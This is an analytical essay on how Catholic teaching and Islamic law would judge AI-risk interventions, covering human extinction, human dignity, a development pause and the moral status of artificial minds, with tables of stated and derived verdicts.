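A verdict is stated if it appears in a tradition's own texts or official statements, and derived if a scholar infers it from the tradition's principles. If a tradition has neither kind of verdict, it is silent. For a derived verdict, the tester writes down the principle, the scholar and any further premise that the inference needs. The tester's own inferences don't count. If they did, no tradition would be silent, because a determined reader can infer a verdict on AI from any scripture.

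The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is an example from outside the six traditions. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson (2026) reports that the church updated its General Handbook in 2025 to warn that AI "cannot replace the gift of divine inspiration". The handbook is an official manual, but none of the six interventions raises the question of whether AI can replace divine inspiration.

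Richardson also reports that Gerrit W. Gong, one of the church's apostles, wants leaders to align AI developments with lasting moral values. This isn't a plus for alignment research, because Gong is talking about which values should guide the field, a question that intervention 1 leaves open. A Latter-day Saint scholar could still argue that those values call for alignment research, and the plus would then be derived. Unless someone has made that argument, the church is silent. Gong has also said that AI is a creation of man and not of God. That remark alone doesn't support a minus for protecting AI welfare, because something that people made could still suffer.

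Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm* points out that Sikhs have no living leader who could issue an official statement, and quotes the scholar Jasjit Singh instead. Singh reasons from Sikh scripture's emphasis on intention and the oneness of humanity. In his view, a tool is acceptable if it leads people towards both oneness and a positive outcome. If he drew a sign from this for one of the interventions, that sign would be derived.

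Silence takes longer to establish because the tester has to work down the whole ranking. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a study of whether AI may have legal personality but does not answer the question. The tester then looks for individual scholars who have answered it, and records silence only if there are none.

### Which dissent to record

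Dissent is serious if it comes from people whom the tradition regards as competent, argues from the tradition's own sources, and reaches a conclusion that would change a sign. Durham University's *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026) divides Catholic theologians into engaged optimists, more guarded thinkers and "radical pessimists", and places the encyclical closest to a middle position. These differences may not change any sign, because an optimist and a pessimist may disagree only about what AI will do, and the test holds such facts fixed. A sign could change if two theologians agreed that a pause lowers extinction risk but disagreed about whether governments may impose one.

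*Donum Veritatis* says that theologians who have difficulties with a Church teaching should raise them with Church authorities, not in the mass media, and that public opposition to Church teaching is not justified. It also denies that the opinions of large numbers of Christians amount to the Church's faith. A tester can accept that polls do not establish doctrine and take the sign from the official teaching, while still recording a theologian's reasoned objection in the notes, whether or not the Vatican approves of it.

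Some traditions have no source that outranks the others. If their sources disagree about a sign, the tester records a split and leaves it out of the main count, then repeats the count twice, once with the split as a plus and once with it as a minus.

### How testers misread a tradition

The easiest mistake is to treat a diverse tradition as if all its members agreed. It usually shows in phrases like "Buddhists believe" with no text, teacher or school attached. Richardson reports that Western-influenced Buddhists often stress existential risk and see AI as amplifying greed and ignorance, while some Eastern Buddhists prefer the idea of humans and AI developing together and even welcome robot monks. A tester who had read only one of these groups could misjudge whether the other would approve of an intervention. Chatbots make the mistake even easier. In Public Square Magazine, Richardson describes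 asking Anthropic's Claude for various religions' statements on AI and getting a 300-word summary with several errors. When Richardson asked for references, Claude replied that it had used no verified sources.

Sympathetic outsiders can also read their own conclusions into a tradition. The entry on Shinto concerns in Richardson's paper names only one person, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Tang proposes AI agents modelled on *kami*, the spirits of particular places in Shinto, as an alternative to a single all-powerful system. After a visit to Japan, Tang had introduced Shinto as a tradition "they have" there and likened *kami* to Taiwan's local earth gods. Richardson also includes in the Shinto perspective Tang's separate remark that alignment must begin from dependent origination, the Buddhist doctrine that everything arises from conditions. Tang was openly borrowing an image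 to describe a good AI system, and Richardson's mistake was to present the proposal as a Shinto view without naming a priest, a shrine or a Shinto scholar.

Two signs of this error are vocabulary from outside the tradition and a conclusion the interpreter would have reached anyway. If the argument is just as strong with the religious terms removed, the tradition only illustrates the conclusion and does not support it.

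Statements by campaigners need particular care. In September 2025 a working group at a Vatican event, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, appealed for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, whose president took part, states that the group addressed the appeal to Pope Leo. The appeal is evidence of what the group wanted from the pope, and a tester who scored it as a Catholic plus for intervention 2 would be attributing the group's request to him. The institute's religion lead is also one of the three lead writers of Richardson's paper.

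A third error is to mistake diplomatic language for a moral position. Richardson's entry on Hindu concerns consists of the declaration from India's 2026 AI Impact Summit, which Richardson describes as grounded in Hindu principles. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration had a Sanskrit motto, "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya" (the welfare of all, the happiness of all). But according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the number at 91, including the European Union, and notes that the text is voluntary. These governments were presumably not endorsing Hindu doctrine. Readers can recognise a diplomatic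 text of this kind because its signatories are states and its wording is so broad that nobody has a reason to refuse it.

The boundary is less clear for the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. Its *History of the Academy* claims that its rulings are fully independent, yet Asharq Al-Awsat has reported that some of the Academy's scholars officially represent their countries. Othman's IIIT book *Collective Ijtihad* puts lack of independence first among the challenges facing collective rulings. Before ruling on AI, the Academy reviewed a charter on the subject from ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation of Muslim countries. The resolution is still a juristic ruling, but the tester should check whether a given clause follows from legal reasoning or just repeats the charter.

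### Whether traditions are too divided to score

A sceptic could say that this care is wasted, because if Catholics, Buddhists and Indigenous peoples each disagree so much among themselves, no sign can belong to a tradition as a whole.

Secular thinkers are divided too. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes the dispute between accelerationists, who want AI progress to run unchecked, and safety advocates, who would rather pause it. Moynihan finds a similar split in Christian history. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly, while medieval mystics looked forward to an end point that would obliterate everything human. So secular opinion also has some religious inheritance. Philosophers still score secular opinion by dividing it into views with definite premises, such as the four baseline views.

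Disagreement alone doesn't make a tradition impossible to score, since total utilitarians also disagree, for example about whether future lives will be worth living. But total utilitarians all use the same criterion, and anyone who gives it up stops being one, whereas a Catholic who rejects a papal judgement is usually still a Catholic. The baseline views are precise because philosophers defined them that way. A tester can make a tradition almost as precise by narrowing it, for example by scoring what popes and Vatican departments teach instead of Catholicism as a whole, but then can't cite all Catholics as supporters of the result.

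Narrowing is easiest to justify for Catholic teaching, because the Church has its own procedure for settling what it teaches. It is harder to justify for Islamic law, where the Academy can advise other jurists but cannot overrule them. With Buddhist, Confucian and Ubuntu thought, the tester will often have to pick a school or a philosopher, and a different choice might change the sign. Narrowing is hardest to justify for Indigenous thought, since the position paper denies that a single Indigenous perspective exists. There the tester should name the people or document behind each sign, and enter a sign for the whole category only if sources from separate peoples agree.

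## Catholic teaching on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

Popes and Vatican departments have written about AI directly, so Catholic teaching on it is easier to identify than that of most traditions. But they have written far more about how people should use AI than about why human extinction would matter. The philosopher Riedener (2021) answers that question in detail in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, drawing on the work of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who remains one of the main authorities in Catholic thought. The official documents take precedence over this reconstruction wherever the two conflict.

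### Three Thomist arguments against extinction

Riedener asks whether Christians should care as much about extinction as utilitarians do, and concludes that they should, for different reasons. The utilitarian case rests on the number of future lives. If ten billion people at a time live good 100-year lives for another billion years, there will be 100 million billion of them. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth about a billion lives. Riedener considers only extinction that humanity brings on itself and that leaves no other intelligence in humanity's place. He also asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, rather than what each person owes.

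Killing the last people on Earth would be wrong simply because it is killing. Riedener asks what extinction would add to that wrong. One of his arguments starts from natural law, the idea that people can discover what God wants of them by studying human nature.

1. God governs the universe by a plan, and morality requires people to follow it.
2. People cannot know the plan directly, but they can infer it from the natural inclinations God gave them.
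3. Those inclinations are to preserve oneself, to have and raise children, and to seek the good that reason recognises, including the truth about God.
4. Humanity therefore has a duty to continue the species.
5. Extinction would end humanity's chance of fulfilling that duty or any other part of its purpose, and nobody could try again.

Aquinas thought the duty to have children falls on "the multitude", so a nun does nothing wrong as long as enough other people become parents. The argument therefore implies that it would be wrong if everyone freely stopped having children, whereas on the person-affecting view this would not matter morally. This would be an odd wrong, since each person's choice might be innocent on its own. Not all Christians have agreed with Aquinas. Riedener notes that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect,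 regarded reproduction as evil.

He expects many modern Christians to reject Aquinas's natural-law conclusions about sex, and he offers looser readings that permit more. A tester scoring official Catholic teaching can't use those readings, because the Church still holds the strict view, for example in forbidding contraception. The strict and loose readings both lead to the same verdict on extinction.

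The argument from humility concerns how humanity would die out. For Aquinas, the gravest sin is pride, or aiming above what God has assigned to us, and decisions over life and death belong to God alone. If people died out because they could not control a technology they had built, they would have overestimated their own mastery. They would also have made a life-and-death decision on an astronomical scale, since they would have prevented all later lives. That scale depends on a claim Riedener adds himself, that actively preventing someone from coming into existence usurps God's authority much as killing does. Without this claim, recklessness with the lives of everyone now alive would still violate humility, but the argument would give little reason to distinguish extinction from a disaster that leaves a few survivors.

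Riedener's remaining argument concerns what the universe would lose if humans went extinct. Aquinas held that humans, alone among bodily creatures, can know the truth about God, and that this capacity makes them God's image and gives them their dignity. For Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from a world whose sole inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun, where nothing bears God's image, whereas for a utilitarian the two differ only in degree. Someone who doubts that human inclinations reveal a divine law can still accept this argument, because Riedener's three arguments are logically independent.

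In Torres's terms this is a further-loss view, but it isn't based on adding up lost happiness. Christian charity could also provide a reason based on lost happiness, if it required people to increase total welfare. Riedener thinks charity is more likely to be about making people happy than about creating more happy people.

### Trust in God as a reason to do nothing

Riedener argues that believing in an all-knowing, all-powerful and loving God who governs events does not excuse Christians from trying to prevent human extinction. Prevention might seem unnecessary to them if God will not let humanity die out, or will do so only for the best. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. Believers may take comfort in the thought that whatever happens on the road has its place in God's plan, but this doesn't mean accidents won't happen, and they still stop at red lights and check their brakes.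 Aquinas, too, held people responsible for failing to take care.

Riedener argues that if God has permitted all the misery of history, God might permit human extinction too. He is replying to the suggestion that extinction is a special case, because God might protect the only bodily creatures made in the divine image and, after the flood in Genesis, promises never again to destroy all life by water. That promise covers only floods, however, and Riedener adds that in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear.

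In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University gives a more ambitious reply. Trust was the natural attitude for believers when people had almost no influence over humanity's long-term survival. The atomic bomb gave people the power to annihilate themselves, and the priest argues that theology must take this into account. Humanity as a whole might fail to live as God intended, just as a person can. The priest also draws on early Christian writers who thought that human conduct and prayer could hasten or delay the end of the world, including Tertullian, who prayed for its delay. If the date is not fixed, believers have no reason to presume that humanity will last until an appointed time.

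A commenter who was raised Catholic but has left the faith objected that the creeds rule out complete extinction before Christ's return. They teach that he will return to judge the living and the dead, so somebody must still be alive then. On that reading, Riedener's arguments would be for preventing something that cannot happen. However, the objection would do little to justify inaction. A handful of survivors would satisfy the creed, so AI could still kill billions of people or end civilisation for good. God might also preserve humanity through people's own precautions. A tester who meets this objection should record it as a dispute about the facts and leave the sign unchanged.

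Dominic Roser, who contributed to the same collection as Riedener, dissents more mildly and suggests that Christianity justifies giving up some control. Riedener is not sure they disagree. If Roser means that Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists, Riedener finds the position unstable, because God's existence would call for either full caution or none, and it is hard to see why God would want people to trust the course of events only up to a point.

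That dilemma seems to overlook a middle position. A person can take every ordinary precaution against extinction and still refuse to pursue total control, for example by rejecting a world government with unlimited powers even if it would reduce the risk a little further. Renouncing control in this sense limits how far people should go to prevent extinction, but it does not excuse them from trying. Riedener thinks his practical conclusions would hold even with only a limited trust in events.

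### Risk reduction as a perfect negative duty

Aquinas introduced the doctrine of double effect, which allows an action with a bad effect if the person intends only the good effect, the good is in proportion to the harm, and the harmful act is necessary to achieve the good. Someone may kill an attacker in self-defence, for instance, while intending only to stay alive. Developers of advanced AI do not generally intend to wipe out humanity, but under this doctrine that alone does not excuse them. Riedener compares humanity to a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. Dangerous technologies promise important benefits, but measures such as safety research would reduce the danger without giving up much of those benefits, so it is unnecessary to develop the technologies without such measures.

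For this argument to work, Riedener has to correct Aquinas, who wrote that bad consequences don't make an act worse if they follow only rarely and by accident. Riedener objects that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it would kill someone below in only 5% of cases. He thinks we would now interpret the doctrine through expected value, which multiplies how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. The correction seems right. Without it, a developer who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could argue that the risk doesn't make the act worse, because a catastrophe would be rare and accidental.

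Riedener also argues that distance in time does not weaken the duty to reduce extinction risk. Aquinas taught that we should love people closely connected to us more than others, which might seem to put a hungry neighbour ahead of anyone who might die in a century. Riedener accepts that charity may be partial, but he denies that reducing extinction risk is charity and places needlessly risking extinction alongside killing. Charity is a positive duty, because it requires people to help, and an imperfect one, because they have some freedom over whom to help and how much. The duty not to kill is negative, because it forbids something, and perfect, because it allows no such freedom. Doing something that will kill a person in a thousand years is just as wrong as doing something that will kill a person next month.

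On the Thomist view Riedener describes, nobody can make up for reckless AI development by giving generously to the poor. A utilitarian would choose between safety work and poverty relief according to which did more good, but a Thomist may not treat the two as interchangeable.

The argument supports a less firm duty than the word "perfect" suggests. Whether a risk is permissible depends on proportion and necessity, so developers may still weigh the danger against the technology's benefits. The duty also applies more clearly to some people than to others. A company that trains a dangerous system may be violating it, whereas someone with no connection to AI who declines to fund safety research looks more like a person who has failed to help. Riedener avoids this difficulty by treating humanity as a single agent, an assumption he admits might be controversial.

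Aquinas also held that some acts are evil whatever their results. A Thomist must not kill an innocent scientist even if doing so would reduce the risk of extinction, whereas a utilitarian presumably ought to. In general, a Thomist may not lie or steal for that purpose either. Riedener expects these prohibitions to make little practical difference, since research and political agreements don't require such acts. They could matter more for enforcement. A Thomist might support a treaty that limits superintelligence but condemn a government that enforced it by assassinating researchers. A plus for the treaty therefore holds only if governments carry it out by permissible means.

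### Replacement by artificial minds

Riedener sets aside the outcome that the pro-successor view welcomes, in which AI replaces humanity, and returns to it at the end only to ask questions. He asks whether people who turned into a non-human AI and left mankind behind would have missed their purpose by failing to preserve the species, or fulfilled it by perfecting their ingenuity. He also asks whether this would be pride or a proper use of human powers, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect form of reason.

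His arguments lead to different conclusions about replacing humanity with artificial minds. The natural law argument counts against replacement because the human species would end. The argument from humanity's special value might permit it, because Aquinas located dignity in the intellect and also believed in angels, which have intellects but no bodies. If an artificial mind could know God, God's image would remain in the world even if humanity disappeared.

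Pope Leo XIV closes this gap in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI. In paragraph 126 he insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", so the tester can record a stated Catholic verdict against successors. The word "surpassed" is harder to interpret. It can hardly forbid machines to outperform people at particular tasks, because the Vatican had already accepted in *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, that they can do so in many fields. Leo is more likely referring to humanity's worth and place in creation. If he meant general ability, the sentence would count against even a superintelligence that people could control, but a tester would need more evidence before adopting that reading.

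Leo discusses transhumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrinal department, discussed the underlying theology at the encyclical's presentation. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, Fernández contrasted progress as overcoming human limits with the encyclical's view that limits are part of what makes someone a person. He added that Christianity also calls people to transcend themselves, but towards the kind of humanity that God dreams of. If limits such as weakness and mortality are part of being a person, a mind without them is not an improved version of a person, which undercuts one argument for successors.

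### Human dignity and the limits it sets

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in the divine image. Reason is part of that image. It includes loving, choosing and desiring as well as knowing, and it belongs to human nature whether a person exercises it "well or poorly". A newborn or someone with dementia therefore has the same dignity as a mathematician. By the same reasoning, a machine that replaces workers doesn't take away their dignity or gain any by doing their work well.

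Catholic teaching limits what governments may do to reduce risk. The Vatican condemns the use of AI for surveillance that aims to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many. It is also wary of "social scoring", in which algorithms rate people on their past behaviour, because people can change. A pause in AI development that depended on such methods would be hard to defend on Catholic grounds, however much it lowered the risk.

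Catholic social teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever they can do properly themselves. Catholic Outlook notes that the Vatican applied the principle to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* and called for regulatory decisions at several levels of society. The Vatican counts international organisations among those levels, so subsidiarity need not rule out a treaty on a danger that no single country can contain.

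### Alignment, power and a slower pace

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo describes AI as "cultivated" rather than built. The word suits modern systems because developers train them on huge amounts of data without writing the rules they will follow, so developers can't predict a system's behaviour from a design alone. That is a reason to do alignment research, though Leo does not judge such research by describing AI this way.

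He is more direct about the limits of alignment, arguing in paragraph 107 that it is not enough if a few people decide which morality the systems will follow. An obedient system could still serve an unjust company or government. In August 2026, he warned that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*). A Catholic can therefore favour research that makes AI controllable and reject the values that its owners choose. The tester should enter that objection under intervention 4, limits on the concentration of AI power, not intervention 1.

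Leo writes in paragraph 106 that slowing development can be a form of responsible care. This gives moral support to a pause, but he doesn't say that governments must impose one. His position is also much weaker than the ban on superintelligence that AI researchers and others asked him to support in 2025.

Some Catholic experts have responded more strongly to the AI industry's own warnings. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, said that the judgement of those closest to the technology deserves great respect. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes an AI system trained on Church teaching, called the warnings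 "reasonable" and "overdue". Both men were relying on expert predictions, not issuing Church teaching.

### Weapons and humanity's survival

When Leo presented the encyclical, he said conversations with industry leaders had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed", a demand he also makes in paragraph 110. Some of those leaders had warned him about autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). Winfield and Santalucia's *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had denounced investment in AI and high-tech weaponry for leading the world towards annihilation.

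The encyclical's fifth chapter covers AI weapons, a subject on which the Church already had a firm position. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, because these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also argues that they make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war must be a last resort. It repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit their use and his rule that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." This rule is very close to intervention 3, human control over lethal and nuclear weapons. But it makes human control necessary, not sufficient, because Catholic teaching can still condemn a nuclear attack on a city when a person has ordered it.

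The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It cites the fear of some AI researchers that such technology could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself" and says this danger deserves serious attention, though it considers deliberate misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". To prevent humanity from destroying itself, it calls for a clear stand against every use of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity. This principle has lasting force, but the ranking of the dangers is a practical judgement from January 2025.

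Leo spoke about extinction more directly on 28 September 2026, when journalists on his flight home from France asked whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. Mares (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* that Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He also denied that the warnings were "fake news". US President Donald Trump had called such fears a "hoax" the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). Leo said, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing's going to happen," and urged dialogue, study and investigation to keep AI from becoming able to destroy humanity.

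This combination of calm and precaution resembles Riedener's answer to the argument from providence, although Leo gave no theological reasons for it. Remarks to journalists carry much less authority than an encyclical. They are good evidence of how seriously Leo takes the risk, but they don't commit Catholics to a particular estimate of it.

### Whether a machine could ever have experiences

Leo writes in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI has no experience and no conscience. *Antiqua et Nova* had already denied that AI can think. A tester needs to know whether these claims are permanent truths about machines or judgements about current systems, because that determines whether new evidence could change the verdict.

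The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* can be read as describing the limits of current AI or of any AI. It contrasts human intelligence with "current AI systems" and says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves room for change. But it also says that AI's logical and mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations", and that only a human person can be morally responsible.

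The case for a permanent denial rests on the Catholic account of the person. Intellect and free will belong to the soul, which forms a single nature with the body, and human intelligence develops through bodily life. On this account, more data and faster chips would not give a machine a soul or a bodily life. Tornielli (2025) takes this side in *AI*, an editorial in the Vatican's newspaper, describing AI as a tool that is "not capable of thinking" and calling it misleading to attribute human characteristics to a machine.

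Aquinas believed that angels have intellects but no bodies, which gives one reason to leave open whether a machine could have a mind. If an intellect can exist without a body, a machine's lack of a human body cannot alone prove that it has no mind. The contrast between machines and developing humans might also weaken if a robot learned from its own sensors over many years. Riedener even asks whether the universe might become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason inhabited it. He doesn't argue that a machine could have such a mind, and those who hold that machines can never have minds could reply that God creates angels, whereas engineers build machines. Still, Riedener's question would make no sense if Thomist principles plainly ruled such minds out.

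Whether machines can feel is also a separate question from whether they can think. Animals can suffer without having what Aquinas meant by an intellect, so proof that machines will never think would not show that they will never suffer. If a machine did suffer, Catholics would have to decide whether it deserved the kind of concern that animals do. Aquinas offers little help, since he thought that people may use animals simply as means and that killing another person's ox wrongs at most its owner. Riedener hopes that many Christians will want to resist this view. The Vatican rejects the idea that created things have value only because they are useful, but it is discussing the natural world, not machines.

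The most defensible reading is that the Church's account of human nature is settled but its denial that machines have experiences is not. Catholics owe the encyclical religious assent, but that doesn't make paragraph 99 definitive teaching about every possible machine. Whether a particular system has experiences is partly a question of fact, and the Vatican's use of "currently" suggests that at least some of its claims about AI could become outdated.

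### Verdicts on the three questions

The first three rows of the table separate different ways in which humanity might end, since the verdicts on them have different sources.

| Question | Catholic verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for humanity to destroy itself? | Yes | Stated in *Antiqua et Nova*; Riedener derives the reasons that go beyond the wrongness of killing |
| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Yes, as a collective failure | Derived from Riedener's natural law argument |
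| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes | Stated in *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 126 |
| What grounds human dignity? | Creation in God's image, whatever a person's abilities | Stated in *Antiqua et Nova* |
| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | No; they are tools without experience or conscience | Stated in *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 99 |
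| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Unsettled | Neither stated nor derived; Riedener only raises the question |

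## Islamic law and ethics on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

When the jurists of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled on AI in Doha in May 2025, they started from permission. Resolution 258 makes the development and use of AI lawful by default, so a developer does not have to justify building a system. Anyone who wants to forbid one has to show that it breaks one of six conditions:

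1. Its purpose, use, funding and results are lawful.
2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The jurists did not mention extinction. A system with a real chance of killing everyone would seem to fail the second and fifth conditions, but they did not specify how likely a threat has to be or whether great benefits could excuse it. The resolution therefore does not settle whether to pause building superintelligence.

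### The Riyadh Charter

Before ruling on AI, the Academy reviewed the Riyadh Charter, which the intergovernmental body ICESCO launched with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) in September 2024. According to a later journal printing of the charter, ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 member countries approved it in March 2025. The two bodies signed an agreement to implement it that December (ICESCO, 2025).

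In a summary for education ministers, ICESCO lists three relevant principles from its *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024): respect for human dignity, human control over AI systems, and "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously enough to avoid unintended harm.

ICESCO (2025) reported that its director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented the charter at the Academy's session and chaired the committee that drafted the decisions. Senior scholars there wanted the charter included in the final recommendations. But the ruling's six conditions include neither precaution nor human control, so a tester should credit those principles to the governments that approved the charter, not to the jurists. ICESCO's mandate was also limited to education, science and culture, and it said it did not wish to infringe on academic, industrial or commercial freedom. Reading the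 charter's "precautionary prudence" as a call to halt superintelligence would overstate it.

Mohammed Al-Issa, head of the Muslim World League, an international Islamic organisation based in Mecca, went somewhat further in April 2026. He argued that people should agree on principles before they develop AI systems, and that humans must keep the final say in major decisions. His main worry, however, was that AI would spread hatred and racism.

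### What extinction would destroy

Islamic law forbids killing the innocent, and the Qur'an likens the unjust killing of one person to the killing of all humanity (5:32). A tester can use the purposes of the law to judge whether extinction would be worse than the killing it involves. Classical jurists, most famously al-Ghazali (d. 1111), held that the law exists to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.

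Extinction would destroy all five essentials that Islamic law protects at once: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Survivors of an ordinary catastrophe can rebuild what they have lost, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. The jurist al-Shatibi (d. 1388) explained in *al-Muwafaqat* how the five depend on one another. Without people bound by the law, nobody would practise religion, and without intellect they could not practise it. Without offspring humanity would not ordinarily last, and without property nobody could make a living.

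Al-Shatibi was explaining why the law protects these five things, not discussing extinction, so the argument needs a further premise. Someone could reply that the law protects people's interests only while people exist, just as a law against theft doesn't require anyone to own anything. On that reading, extinction would be no worse than the deaths it involved.

Lineage is the hardest of the five to interpret this way. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali wrote that marriage exists to preserve offspring, so that the world should not be without humankind. He compared a man who avoids having children to a servant whose master gives him seed, tools and good land, and who leaves the field unsown. Yet in the same work he allowed withdrawal as contraception. The two positions are consistent if humanity must continue but no particular couple must have a child, much as Aquinas thought.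 On that reading, if everyone freely stopped having children, they would defeat a purpose that God gave to marriage, even though nobody died early.

Concern for later generations also appears early in the Islamic tradition. In al-Bukhari's hadith collection, which records the words and acts of the Prophet and his companions, Umar, the second caliph, explains that he did not divide conquered land among his soldiers because he was keeping it for future Muslims. This shows that later generations have claims on people now alive, but it adds little to the case for bringing them into existence.

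### Stewardship and dignity

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a steward or deputy, on earth (2:30). Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, applies this role, called *khilafa*, to AI. Stewards must protect creation from harm, but they must also develop it in ways that reflect God's compassion, wisdom and justice, which can include building AI.

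In another verse, God offers "the Trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it in fear, and humanity accepts it (33:72). Commentators commonly take the Trust to be moral responsibility. A trustee who stakes the owner's property on a bet does wrong even if the bet pays off. By the same reasoning, a company that gambled with humanity's survival would be at fault even if everyone lived.

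In Qur'an 17:70, God honours "the children of Adam" without restricting the honour to believers or to the capable. This is a broader basis for dignity than stewardship, because people can fail as stewards and newborns cannot yet act as stewards. Stewardship is then the task that comes with the honour, but being human is enough to receive it, so a machine could not acquire this particular dignity by becoming more intelligent.

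AI also could not take dignity away from people by outperforming them. Abdelnour discusses the work of Yusuf Çelik, who draws on the mystic Ibn al-'Arabi and expects AI to surpass people in intelligence and power. Çelik believes humans are distinguished by their ability to respond to God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle.

### How jurists weigh benefits against harms

Neither the five protected objects nor stewardship shows how much risk is too much. Some scholars judge this using *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in the United States, adapts this method to AI. Its model is the Qur'an's treatment of wine and gambling, which have some benefit, but their sin is greater (2:219). Balancing applies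 only where the law doesn't already clearly prohibit an act.

The method has five parts:

1. Ask which of the five protected objects the technology serves or endangers, and apply the established legal maxims. One of these gives preventing harm priority over securing benefits.
2. Check whether the technology really belongs to the classical category that seems to cover it. A system that learns and acts unpredictably may not be a mere tool.
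3. Find out how it works and what it does to people in practice.
4. Consider its likely and long-term consequences.
5. Set priorities by the number of people affected, the severity of the harm, its certainty and the availability of alternatives.

AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the method to AI systems that issue fatwas. Such systems could give easier access to Muslims who have no scholar nearby. AbuTaleb and colleagues class this access as an improvement, but the integrity of religion as a necessity. They conclude that AI must not issue fatwas independently but may help scholars search and organise texts, which would secure many of the benefits with less danger.

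Suppose launching a superintelligence carries a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases. Extinction would destroy all five protected objects, but the cures would protect life, which is also a necessity, so this case is harder to decide than the one about fatwas. The priorities in the fifth part also conflict, because no harm could be more widespread or severe than extinction, yet it is unlikely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, but AbuTaleb and colleagues don't tell jurists to multiply harms by their probabilities, and they give no weights for trading severity against certainty. Alternatives may matter more, since there would be less reason to take the risk if narrower AI systems could find many of the same cures.

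### Two readings of a pause

Two rules in Islamic law seem to support opposite conclusions about pausing AI development. *Sadd al-dhara'i'*, blocking the means to harm, lets jurists restrict something before the harm is immediate or certain. The other rule gives more weight to definite harms than to speculative benefits.

Jurists who begin with the first rule may prohibit superintelligence as a possible path to extinction. They could lift the prohibition once developers showed that they could control such a system, so the rule supports a conditional pause more clearly than a permanent ban.

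This reasoning needs limits, or jurists could use it to forbid almost anything. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi reported agreement that nobody may dig wells in public roads, where people will fall in, and that farmers may grow grapes even though some people will make wine from them. A 1% risk of extinction looks more like the vineyard than the well. The comparison is weak, though, because jurists can observe how often grapes become wine, whereas nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. Illegal wine also does far less harm than extinction, since a society can survive some of it.

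If jurists begin with the second rule, the answer depends on what they classify as definite. A pause would certainly cost some developers income and delay some products. If preventing extinction counts as a speculative benefit, the rule counts against the pause. But the cures that superintelligence might bring are speculative too, so losing them is not a definite harm.

| Starting point | Treated as definite | Treated as speculative | Result for a pause |
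|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the means to harm | Nothing needs to be | Extinction | Favourable |
| Definite harms first, counting the costs of a pause | Lost income and delayed products | Extinction prevented | Unfavourable |
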